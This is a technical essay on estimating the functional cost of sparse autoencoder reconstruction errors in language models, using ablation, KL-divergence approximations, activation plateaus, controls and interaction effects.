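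Engels and colleagues explain their results by dividing the error into three parts: features without a latent, dense variation that no small set of latents can represent, and mistakes the SAE introduces when estimating the features it does have. They expect the linear map to pick up mostly the missing features and the dense variation, and to miss most of the introduced mistakes. In a simulation based on one SAE's own reconstructions, they added known amounts of noise to stand in for the dense variation and the introduced mistakes. Their estimates of these amounts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true values. The test worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it depends on activations resembling the SAE's output.

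In the middle layers, the amount of error that the map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code for each activation, while keeping the same decoder vectors and number of active latents. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Encoder mistakes like those in the three-feature example therefore seem to account for only a small part of the loss in these SAEs.

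They also tested how each part of the error affects the model's predictions. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced x with x̂ plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much this reduced the increase in cross-entropy caused by the SAE. Each part reduced it roughly in proportion to the part's size, though the linear part perhaps had a slightly larger effect than expected. As a whole, then, the directions that these SAEs miss are ones the model uses. But the result is an average over the whole error, so it doesn't show whether any particular direction matters.

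*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) later applied the same analysis to Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained on clinical text, comparing them with general-purpose ones. On clinical text, the specialized SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. An SAE trained on more suitable text can therefore learn some of the structure that general-purpose SAEs miss.

None of the five causes shows whether the model uses the signal along u. A low-variance signal can still have a large effect if later layers apply large weights to it. For example, a signal with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 50 has the same effect as one with a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 1. A rare feature may be decisive on the few tokens where it appears. Interference depends on which other features are active. The SAE's developers choose the sparsity penalty and the training text, and changing either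 can raise or lower r without changing the language model.

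## How is the model's dependence on a direction measured?

To test whether a model uses the values along u, experimenters replace each s with another value c, a procedure that researchers call ablation. The new activation is

x′ = x − (s − c)u

Because u has length one, the projection of x′ onto u is s − (s − c) = c, and the part of x at right angles to u stays the same. For x = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), where s = 2.6, setting c = 0 gives x′ = (1.44, −1.08) and setting c = 2 gives x′ = (2.64, 0.52). The remaining layers then run on x′.

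### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets c to 0. Mean ablation sets c to μ, the mean of s over a chosen set of tokens. Resample ablation sets c to the value of s from another, randomly chosen input. All three delete the same information, since c no longer carries any information about the current input, but their effects can be very different. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish this deletion from what they call spoofing, in which the new value makes later layers respond as if the input were a different one, or unlike anything in the training data.

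Zero ablation is especially prone to spoofing because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, the zero point is arbitrary. If s has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero shifts its value on a typical token by ten standard deviations, to a value that later layers may never have received in training. It also removes a constant offset of 10 that those layers may rely on. The output could change a great deal even if the model doesn't use the variation in s. Zero ablation makes more sense for an SAE latent, which is zero whenever it is off.

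Mean ablation keeps the offset and removes only what varies across the chosen text, so the result depends on which text is chosen. For example, if u tracks whether a text is in French, mean ablation on an all-French sample removes almost nothing.

Resampling tests how the model responds to a value taken from a different input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many insertions. If s is 0 on half of all tokens and 4 on the rest, mean ablation inserts 2, which never occurs naturally, while resampling inserts 0 or 4.

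Even resampling can produce unnatural activations when it replaces only one projection, because x′ then combines one input's value along u with the rest of another input's activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside it. They also found that changing a language model's activations along a single mean direction moved them away from their natural distribution. They consider such a shift harmless if later layers don't respond to it, but harmful if it activates pathways that are inactive on natural inputs.

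To limit spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least, which they call optimal ablation. They compared it with other methods by ablating whole attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11 percent of the effect of zero ablation, 18 percent of the effect of resampling and 33 percent of the effect of mean ablation. Since every method deletes all the information, the additional effect of the other methods must come from spoofing. This additional effect may be smaller for a single direction, because replacing the value along one direction can introduce much less misleading information.

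### Choosing an outcome

Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with its original predictions, as KL divergence does, because they aim to explain the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead uses cross-entropy on the task to search for optimal constants.

If the text follows the model's own probabilities, the expected rise in cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, the sum of p log(p/q), where p and q are the model's probabilities before and after the direction is removed. On human text the two can differ. If the model uses a direction in a way that makes its predictions worse, removing it lowers cross-entropy, so the change is negative, whereas KL is never negative. KL is therefore the better test of whether the model uses a direction, although cross-entropy is better for testing whether that use improves the predictions.

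Task accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the only other token gains the difference, the KL divergence is 0.23 nats but accuracy stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the answer wrong, though the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats.

### The effect of a small displacement

Let K(δ) be the KL divergence after moving the activation a distance δ along u on one token. K is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its slope at zero is also zero. For small displacements, the leading term is therefore the squared one:

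K(δ) ≈ ½fδ²

The local sensitivity f depends on the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Let aₜ be the rate at which the logit of token t changes as δ increases, and pₜ the token's original probability. For small δ,

K(δ) ≈ log(Σ pₜ exp(aₜδ)) − δ Σ pₜaₜ

Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

f = Σ pₜaₜ² − (Σ pₜaₜ)²

The quantity f is the variance of aₜ across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is zero if every logit rises at the same rate, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. In matrix form, f = uᵀJᵀFJu. J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to x, and F is the Fisher information of the next-token distribution, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the logits change. The product JᵀFJ measures how fast the distribution changes as x changes at the layer under study.

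For example, suppose two tokens are equally likely and moving along u raises one of their logits by 1 per unit. Then f = 0.25, and the estimated KL divergence for a displacement of 0.4 is 0.02 nats, which is within 1 percent of the exact value.

Ablation moves each token by c − s, so A is about half the average of f(s − c)². If f is unrelated to the size of the displacement, one can average the two separately, taking f as its mean over tokens:

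| Ablation | Mean squared displacement | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | σ² | ½fσ² |
| Resample | 2σ² | fσ² |
| Zero | σ² + μ² | ½f(σ² + μ²) |

Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, zero ablation has 101 times the effect of mean ablation.

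Judging by Li and Janson's median ratios, resampling did a little less than twice the damage of mean ablation, which is close to the prediction. But if f were the same on every input, the mean would also be the constant that does the least damage, and the best constant they found did only a third as much damage as the mean. So for whole components, either f varies a lot between inputs or the displacements are too large for the formula to be accurate.

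For mean ablation, A ≈ ½fσ², so A depends on both how much the activation varies along u (σ) and how strongly the model responds to each unit of variation (f). A direction with σ = 5 and f = 0.01 has A = 0.125 nats, and so does one with σ = 0.5 and f = 1. Readers can estimate f as 2A/σ² if a paper reports both A and σ.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a large effect. Suppose s is 5 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest, with f = 0.1. Mean ablation has an effect of about 1.2 nats on the tokens where the feature is present, but the average, A, is only 0.012 nats. A report should give the effect on those tokens separately.

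The formula fails for large displacements even if the logits change in proportion to δ. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and moving along u raises the second token's logit by 1 per unit. At δ = 8 the formula predicts a divergence of 0.32 nats, but the true value is 3.35, because the second token is now the more likely one.

The derivation also covers only a change at a single token. If the experimenter ablates the direction throughout a passage, changes at earlier tokens affect later predictions through attention. These effects can add up when the displacements share a sign, as they would for a direction that marks French text.

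### Activation plateaus

Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that later layers suppress small displacements. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) fed ten-token passages to GPT-2 small. Just before the second layer, they rotated the last token's residual stream towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. They had predicted such plateaus from the theory that a model with more features than dimensions must filter out interference between its features.

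GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If an activation's length were spread evenly over them, removing one direction would rotate it by about 2 degrees, far less than 40. Most single-direction ablations would therefore stay on the plateau, although removing many directions together might not.

A flat start in KL divergence is weak evidence on its own, because the quadratic formula also predicts one, with a tenth of the displacement giving a hundredth of the divergence. A better test is the distance between late-layer activations, which grows in proportion to a small displacement if the model responds smoothly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used this measure on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, moving from one prompt's activation to another's in 50 steps. The output changed almost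 linearly between similar prompts, but between dissimilar ones it stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became sharper with model size and with training, and untrained models showed almost none.

The response isn't flat everywhere, though. In an earlier write-up of experiments on GPT-2 small, Lee reports that for perturbations at layer 6, the distance at layer 11 grew linearly for small displacements. This result is an average over about 2 million tokens, which could hide plateaus on individual tokens, but the quadratic approximation does require linear growth.

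Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, studied the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter as more layers separated the change from the measurement. Freezing the outputs of the MLP blocks eliminated them, but freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus also persisted in a version of the model without layer normalization, which rescales activations between components. At the boundary between plateaus, the MLP blocks became much more sensitive to their inputs. A value of f measured on a plateau can therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a displacement that crosses the boundary.

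Attenuation may contribute. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that the projection of an injected vector onto its original direction decays exponentially over later layers. Those layers may have moved the signal to other directions, so the decay alone does not prove that the model has discarded it.

Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception to the pattern, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They also tested how displacements along two directions combine. Let d₁ and d₂ be the displacements along the two directions, each divided by the displacement needed to leave the plateau along that direction alone. They fitted an exponent p such that mixtures leave the plateau when

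d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ = 1

A quadratic response gives p = 2, and random directions and principal components had roughly this exponent. For directions built from matched prompts, such as sentences that differ only in gender, the median was 2.3. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions must be about 5 percent longer than a single one to leave the plateau, so the quadratic formula would slightly overstate the effect of mixing feature directions. The exponent describes the shape of the plateau's edge, not how the effect grows with distance.

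The measured sensitivity also depends on the starting activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around activations assembled from SAE latents, so sensitivity around an SAE's reconstruction may differ from sensitivity around the original activation.

### Effects that change with context

The same displacement can affect the output differently from one text to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on three SAEs for the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They set one latent to zero in each of up to 64 contexts where it was active, ran the model on the altered reconstruction, and compared the logits with those from the unaltered reconstruction. Setting a latent to zero always subtracts the same decoder vector, scaled by the latent's activity, so only the size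 of the initial displacement varies between contexts.

The logit changes seldom shared a direction. Of the 10,632 latents that help the model recall which country a city is in and had enough data to analyse, only 25 consistently pushed the logits one way. About a fifth had effects confined to a few dimensions, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. In a second group, selected for being active on nearly every example of tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 of 239 cases had a consistent direction. Copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise different logits, so a latent that supports copying has no single output to promote. The results come from one layer of one model, and the method left more than half of the cases in each group without a defined pattern.

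In one SAE, removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent on a task in which the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary words. Averaging logit changes over contexts could miss such an effect because opposite changes cancel. KL divergences are never negative, so averaging them would include it.

The formula for A can also be inaccurate because f varies with context. If f is larger on tokens where s is far from its mean, A exceeds ½fσ² even for small displacements, and if f is smaller there, A is less than ½fσ². Averaging the product f(s − μ)² over tokens, instead of multiplying the separate averages of f and (s − μ)², avoids this error.

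### An effect that runs through normalization

The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into logits, so multiplying u by it shows which tokens u promotes directly. This misses any effect that passes through other parts of the model, including the normalization just before the unembedding. In many models, this normalization is RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its root-mean-square size.

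The unembedding matrix maps some directions to almost zero, but components along them still add to the activation's length. Suppose the part that determines the logits has length 3, and the component along such a direction is 4. The total length is then 5 instead of 3, so normalization shrinks every logit to three-fifths of its value without that component. A gap of 3 between two tokens' logits becomes 1.8. The more likely token's probability falls from 95 to 86 percent, and the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is, rises from 0.19 to 0.41 nats. The same token remains the most likely, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the change either.

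*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that SAEs devote latents to this subspace. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, only 0.4 percent of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions that the unembedding matrix reads most weakly. But three-quarters of those latents were dense (active on more than 10 percent of tokens), and they made up 40 percent of the SAE's dense latents. Dense latents often come in pairs with opposite decoder vectors, because a latent's activation cannot be negative and so one latent can cover only half of a line. Earlier work had found that the subspace accounts for much of the stream's length, so reconstructing it would reduce an SAE's error whether or not the model uses it.

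To test whether the model uses it, Sun and colleagues set the activation's value along each latent's decoder direction to that of the SAE's fixed decoder offset, which is another choice of c. This ablation changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more for some latents than for 50 randomly chosen ones. They then repeated it for the pair with the strongest effect while holding the normalization factor at its original value. The change in entropy was much smaller, which indicates that most of the original effect came through normalization. Ablating other latents in the subspace had little effect on entropy, so not every direction in the subspace has this role.

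The quadratic formula can also miss this mechanism. In the example above, if the component along the direction were 0, a small displacement would hardly change the total length, and f would be zero. When the component is 4, the same displacement changes the length, and f is positive.

### Controls

A raw value of A is hard to interpret without a comparison to control directions, which should have about the same variance as u, measured on the same tokens. Random directions usually have less variance than a direction chosen for study. If u has a standard deviation of 4 and a random direction has one of 0.5, ablating u will give an A 64 times as large even when f is the same for both.

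Equal displacements do not fully solve the problem, because models also respond more strongly, per unit of displacement, along directions in which their activations naturally vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared directions at equal displacements. Uniformly random directions changed the output less than differences between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations. SAE decoder vectors all had more effect than the uniformly random directions, but some had less effect than the covariance-matched ones, depending on the SAE's design and sparsity. The choice of control also matters in a dispute over whether SAE errors do unusual damage.

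The original plateau experiments found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim identified a flaw in this comparison. Moving towards any target also subtracts part of the starting activation, which itself has a large effect. When they removed that component, real and covariance-matched random directions had nearly the same effect. In a note since added to the original post, Heimersheim expresses less confidence in the original finding about sensitivity but does not question the plateaus themselves.

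Controls for SAE latents should be active about as often and as strongly as the latents being tested. Hoang and colleagues removed 20 random sets of other latents matched in this way, each the same size as the tested set. In the experiment where removing nine latents cut accuracy to 18 percent, removing the control sets left it at 94 percent on average. On a task that required applying made-up rules, removing 20 latents from another SAE cut accuracy to 18 percent, compared with 92 percent for the controls. Removing the controls also lowered accuracy, so the effect specific to the chosen latents is the difference between the two figures, not the full drop from 100 percent.

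## How do the two measurements combine into a functional cost?

The functional cost of an SAE is the change in the model's output when the SAE's values replace the original ones. To measure it for a single direction, an experimenter changes the activation only along u, putting ŝ in place of s:

x′ = x + (ŝ − s)u

This has the same form as ablation, with ŝ as the replacement value, so the quadratic approximation applies again. Each token moves a distance ŝ − s, which produces a KL divergence of about ½f(ŝ − s)². If the local sensitivity f is unrelated to the size of the error, the average over tokens is ½f times the mean squared error. By the definition of V, the mean squared error is Vσ², and the effect of mean ablation is A ≈ ½fσ². Therefore

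functional cost ≈ ½fVσ² = V × A

This relation follows from the definitions by elementary algebra and is not taken from the literature. The same is true of every derivation and numerical example below without a cited source.

A is the damage from losing all the variation along u, and V is the fraction of that damage that the SAE causes. V can exceed 1: at V = 1.4, using the SAE's values does 40 percent more damage than replacing every value with the mean. The formula uses the A from mean ablation, so an A from resampling should be halved first.

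### A better correlation can cost more

In a hypothetical case, two directions have the same sensitivity, f = 0.02. For both, g = r and the means agree, so V = 1 − r².

| | Weak direction | Strong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5 |
| r | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| V | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| A (nats) | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| V × A (nats) | 0.0023 | 0.0050 |

The strong direction has about twice the functional cost of the weak one, even though the SAE loses only 2% of the variance along the strong direction and 90% along the weak one. Since f is the same for both, the functional cost depends only on the absolute mean squared error, which is 0.50 for the strong direction and 0.23 for the weak one. The correlation doesn't show this difference because it measures each error relative to that direction's own variance. The strong direction would need r = 0.995 to match the weak one's functional cost.

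Combining the two values of r with the two values of A gives four cases:

| | High A (0.25 nats) | Low A (0.0025 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| High r (0.99) | 0.0050 nats: a small part of a large effect | 0.00005 nats: negligible |
| Low r (0.3) | 0.23 nats: most of a large effect | 0.0023 nats: most of a small effect |

A low r with a high A is a warning sign, because V can't be smaller than 1 − r². A high r doesn't guarantee a low cost, because the costs in the table are calculated for a reconstruction with the right gain and mean. A constant offset of two standard deviations in the reconstruction along the strong direction would leave r at 0.99 but raise the estimated cost to about 1 nat.

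### When error and sensitivity vary together

The derivation multiplied the average of f by the average squared error, which is only valid if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the model is sensitive to u on half of all tokens, where f = 0.04, and insensitive to it on the other half, where f = 0. The variance of s is 1 on both halves and V is 0.2. Then A is 0.01 and V × A is 0.002. The true cost is 0.004 if all the SAE's errors are on the sensitive half, and zero if they are all on the other half.

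Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result about interventions on SAE latents. They compare the effect that a linear probe predicts for an edit with the edit's first-order effect, computed from gradients. The difference splits exactly into three terms, one of which is the covariance between the edit and the model's sensitivity. This covariance is zero for steering, which adds the same vector every time, but generally not for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on how active the latent is. They give rarely active latents as the typical case of a nonzero covariance. Their theorem concerns signed changes in an answer's log probability. KL divergence has no first-order term, so the matching quantity for V × A is the covariance between f and the squared error.

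One of their examples shows how poorly the size of an edit can predict its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". When they removed the latent that a statistical importance method ranked first, the probability barely changed. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients predicted the direction of a single latent's ablation effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, while probes did so in 17 to 35 percent.

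Weighting each token by its own sensitivity fixes the problem for small displacements:

functional cost ≈ A × [mean of f(s − ŝ)²] / [mean of f(s − μ)²]

with A measured by mean ablation as before. The fraction is a version of V that counts errors in proportion to how much the model responds to them. Computing f takes one directional derivative of the logits per token, so this version needs access to the model as well as the list of pairs.

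### Two ways for a low correlation to be harmless

The simpler way is that the model doesn't use the direction. Both f and A are then close to zero, so the functional cost is close to zero even when V = 1. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this geometrically. The matrix JᵀFJ from the previous section defines a distance between activations based on how much the model's predictions differ. Two activations can be far apart in ordinary distance, which SAE training penalizes, but close together by this measure, or the reverse. The paper uses this idea as motivation and doesn't compute the predictive distance in its experiments.

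Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, looked for directions of this kind in Gemma-2-2B. They measured how small changes at layer 12 affect the activations at the final layer, and averaged the matrix of derivatives over 1,000 prompts. They divided the 2,304 dimensions into 1,536 "live" ones, which the average matrix amplifies most, and 768 "quiet" ones. A fairly small number of directions account for most of the amplification. They caution that a quiet direction may still carry meaning or matter in some contexts.

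Their averaging also lets opposite effects cancel. If a direction's effects change sign between contexts, as they do for many latents that Hoang and colleagues studied, the direction could count as quiet even if f is large in every context. A direction is safe to lose only if the average of its squared effects is small.

Low correlation can also be harmless when the model does use the direction, as long as it doesn't use the variation that the SAE lost. In the earlier example, a feature adds 5 units to s on 1 percent of tokens, over a background with a standard deviation of 1. If the background is always either +1 or −1, s is 4 or 6 on tokens with the feature and −1 or 1 on all others. Suppose a later layer responds only when s is above 3, and that a missing response changes the prediction by 2 nats.

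Mean ablation sets s to 0.05 on every token, which removes the response wherever the feature is present. A is therefore 2 nats on those tokens and 0.02 nats averaged over all tokens. An SAE that keeps the feature but drops the background returns 5 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Its correlation is 0.45 and V is 0.80, so V × A is 0.016 nats. But the actual functional cost is zero, because every value stays on the same side of the threshold.

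The SAE that keeps the background and drops the feature has r = 0.90 and V = 0.20, so V × A gives an estimated functional cost of 0.004 nats. This SAE removes the response on every token with the feature, so its actual functional cost is 0.02 nats, the same as ablation. In this example, V × A is five times too low for this SAE and too high for the other, and it ranks them in the wrong order.

The zero depends on the background never coming near the threshold. If the background followed a bell curve, the SAE that keeps the feature would put about 0.16 percent of tokens on the wrong side of the threshold, compared with 1.1 percent for mean ablation. If errors in both directions count equally, the SAE's functional cost is about a seventh of A, well below the 80 percent predicted from V.

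V × A fails here because it assumes that a unit of error has the same effect at every value of s. If an experimenter knew that the later layer only distinguishes values above 3 from values below it, they could compute V for that yes-or-no response instead of for s. V would then be 0 for the SAE that keeps the feature and about 1 for the other. Usually nobody knows the response in advance, so the functional cost has to be measured by running the model with ŝ in place of s.

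### Errors along several directions

An SAE makes errors along many directions at once, and their costs don't simply add up. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors along two directions at right angles. To second order, the KL divergence is

K ≈ ½f₁e₁² + ½f₂e₂² + ce₁e₂

where c comes from the off-diagonal part of JᵀFJ and measures how far the two directions affect the output in the same way. If the model responds only to the sum of the two components, then f₁, f₂ and c are all equal. Set them to 0.1 and let each error be 1 unit. Either error alone costs 0.05 nats. Both together shift the sum by 2, which costs 0.2 nats, twice the total of the separate costs. If one error is +1 and the other −1, the sum doesn't change and neither does the output.

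Over many tokens, the functional cost depends on the correlation ρ between the errors. If the errors average zero and have a mean square of 1 along each direction, the expected cost is 0.1(1 + ρ) nats, which equals the sum of the separate costs when the errors are independent. Small correlations matter when there are many directions. Suppose the model responds to the sum of 100 components, and the error along each has a cost of 0.0001 nats alone. The total would be 0.01 nats if the errors were independent, but 0.109 nats, nearly eleven times as much, if every pair had a correlation of 0.1.

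The choice of directions partly determines how much the costs interact. In the two-component example, we could instead measure error along the sum direction, (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and the difference direction, (u₁ − u₂)/√2. Equal errors then lie entirely along the sum direction, while opposite errors lie entirely along the difference direction and don't affect the model's output. The eigenvectors of the average of JᵀFJ generalize these two directions. If the errors are unrelated to the sensitivity, the average costs along those eigenvectors sum to the average total cost. A direction from a probe or an SAE latent will rarely be one of these eigenvectors.

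Similar mathematics applies to quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) approximates the resulting KL divergence with a quadratic formula in the rounding errors, then drops the cross terms because the full matrix is too large to compute. Adding up V × A over several directions also leaves out the cross terms. This is riskier for an SAE because one wrong latent shifts the reconstruction along every direction that overlaps with its decoder vector, so the errors along those directions are correlated.

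*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) changed several latents together and tested how well their individual effects predicted the joint effect. For steering on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, adding up the individual effects left a residual of 0.64. Including the effects of pairs reduced the residual to 0.39 and raised a score for ranking the combinations correctly from 0.59 to 0.78. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the fraction of variance unexplained barely correlated with errors in predicting joint effects (rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.03). These experiments changed latents deliberately, and reconstruction errors may combine differently.

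### A test with three interventions

Running the model avoids most of these assumptions. Three interventions together can separate the explanations above:

- Ablation removes the variation along u from the original activation: x + (μ − s)u.
- Insertion puts only the SAE's value into the original activation: x + (ŝ − s)u.
- Restoration puts the original value back into the full reconstruction: x̂ + (s − ŝ)u.

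The result of ablation or insertion is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The result of restoration is the gain, which is the divergence with x̂ minus the divergence after restoring s. If the quadratic approximation holds, the gain equals the divergence from insertion plus the cross term between the error along u and all the other errors. In the example where two equal errors together produce a divergence of 0.2 nats, inserting one error produces 0.05 nats, and restoring one value reduces the divergence by 0.15 nats. If the errors are opposite, inserting one still produces 0.05 nats, but restoring one value increases the divergence by 0.05 nats because the remaining error is no longer cancelled.

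| Ablation effect | Insertion cost | Restoration gain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Small | The model makes little use of u on this text |
| Large | Small | Small | The model uses u, and the SAE keeps what it uses |
| Large | Large | About equal to insertion | The SAE loses something the model uses along u |
| Large | Large | Near zero or negative | Other errors cancel the error along u |
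| Any | Small | Large | Other errors add to the error along u, or the model is more sensitive around x̂ |
| Small | Large | Any | The SAE's values along u are further off than the mean would be |

The ablation effect can be large and the insertion cost small whether r is high or low. If r is low, comparing the insertion cost with V × A shows whether the model depends on the lost variation. An insertion cost far below V × A means that it mostly doesn't, as in the threshold example. If the ablation effect is small but the insertion cost is large, the errors must either be large, because of noise or a constant offset, or be concentrated on the tokens where the model is most sensitive.

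If insertion does little harm but restoration helps a lot, the cause could be an interaction specific to u or the model's general sensitivity around x̂. Insertion starts from a real activation, while restoration starts from a reconstruction. The plateaus where small changes have little effect on the model may be missing around reconstructions. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can repeat both measurements along control directions where the SAE makes errors of similar size. If restoration also helps more than insertion harms along those directions, the cause is probably general sensitivity around x̂.

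Engels and colleagues used a form of restoration when they added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction. They measured cross-entropy, but KL divergence is safer here too, because inserting an SAE can lower cross-entropy. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report such a case for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *ScopeSAE*. With 64 active latents, their SAE lowered cross-entropy by 0.20, while two other designs raised it by 0.10 and 0.11. They attribute the improvement to removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. However, their method uses the gradient for the correct next token to choose which layer to replace on each token, so the choice may leak information about the answer.

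### Ablation as a yardstick in a neutrino model

Some researchers already scale an SAE's effect by an ablation effect, although for the whole activation instead of one direction. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) does this for PolarBERT, a transformer trained on data from the IceCube neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarizes each event as 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses them to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

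The SAE for this summary has 1,024 latents, with an average of 16 active per event, and explains 99.4 percent of the variance. Replacing the summary with its reconstruction turned the predicted direction by 0.65 degrees on average. Ablating the summary by replacing it with the average summary turned the prediction by 56 degrees, so reconstruction changed the prediction about 1 percent as much as ablation did. The 0.65 degrees is also far smaller than the model's median error of about 51 degrees.

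For small displacements, an angle grows in proportion to the displacement and KL divergence grows with its square, so comparing these angles with V × A requires taking the square root of V. For an unexplained share of 0.006, the square root is 0.077, which predicts a turn of about 4 degrees. The measured turn is less than a sixth of that. Either most of the error lies along directions that have little or no effect on the direction head, or the head responds less than proportionally to small changes. The comparison is rough because the study reports average angles, while the square-root rule holds for root-mean-square angles.

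Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also measured the head's sensitivity by averaging JᵀJ over 8,000 events, where J here contains the derivatives of the predicted direction. On separate events, a single axis accounted for 98 percent of the total sensitivity. That total came from a minority of very sensitive events. For the median event, the axis accounted for none of the event's own sensitivity, because the head barely responded to small changes on most events. Multiplying average sensitivity by average error along this axis could therefore give a badly wrong estimate, so the sensitivity-weighted version of V would be needed.

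The same activation can have different functional costs for different outputs. The researchers trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict how large PolarBERT's error would be. They then zeroed a latent that responds to bright events with little noise. This changed the direction head's error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as zeroing comparable latents did. In the second head, it multiplied (predicted error + 1 degree) by about 1.36. V depends only on the activation and the SAE, so it is the same for both heads. The cost differs because A depends on which output the experimenter measures.

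### A bound for the whole reconstruction

Measured costs are averages over a sample, and new text could give different ones. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a statistical guarantee, which they call a certificate. It bounds the original model's expected loss on new text, R(M), by way of the model with the SAE inserted:

R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη

P is the model running on the SAE's reconstruction, using only latents that were active at least once in a separate calibration sample. ε is the average absolute per-sequence difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE. η is the probability that new text activates a latent that was never active in the calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Replacing R(P), ε and η with estimates from held-out text adds a margin proportional to one over the square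 root of the number of sequences.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out sequences are independent draws from the same distribution as the new text, and that the model, the SAE and the set of permitted latents were fixed beforehand. It also requires a bounded loss, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which limits the loss on any token to about 18 bits for Llama-3-8B.

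The certificate counts as informative if its bound is lower than the loss from uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. At layers 4 to 16, the bound could not get that low even with unlimited data, though it could at layers 20 to 30. This is a low standard, since layer 20 can meet it even though the SAE there raised the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits and kept the model's most likely token the same only 36 percent of the time. The results probably understate what these SAEs can do, because they ran with 64 active latents per token although their developers trained them with 192.

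The certificate bounds the original model's loss, not the functional cost. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that one can bound this loss more tightly without an SAE. They use the SAE to test whether it preserves enough to support any useful bound. When the SAE raises the loss on every sequence, the increase enters the bound twice, once in R(P) and once in ε. At layer 30, where the SAE raised the loss by 0.9 bits, the bound with unlimited data is 7.2 bits, or 1.9 bits above the original loss.

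They also traced how errors grow through the network by passing the activation and its reconstruction through a few more layers and comparing the resulting predictions. Errors introduced at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while those introduced at layer 24 or later grew little. The same unexplained share can therefore affect predictions much more at one layer than at another. GPT-2 small's certificates varied much less by layer. He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction errors may also affect the model's behaviour more when they occur in attention activations.

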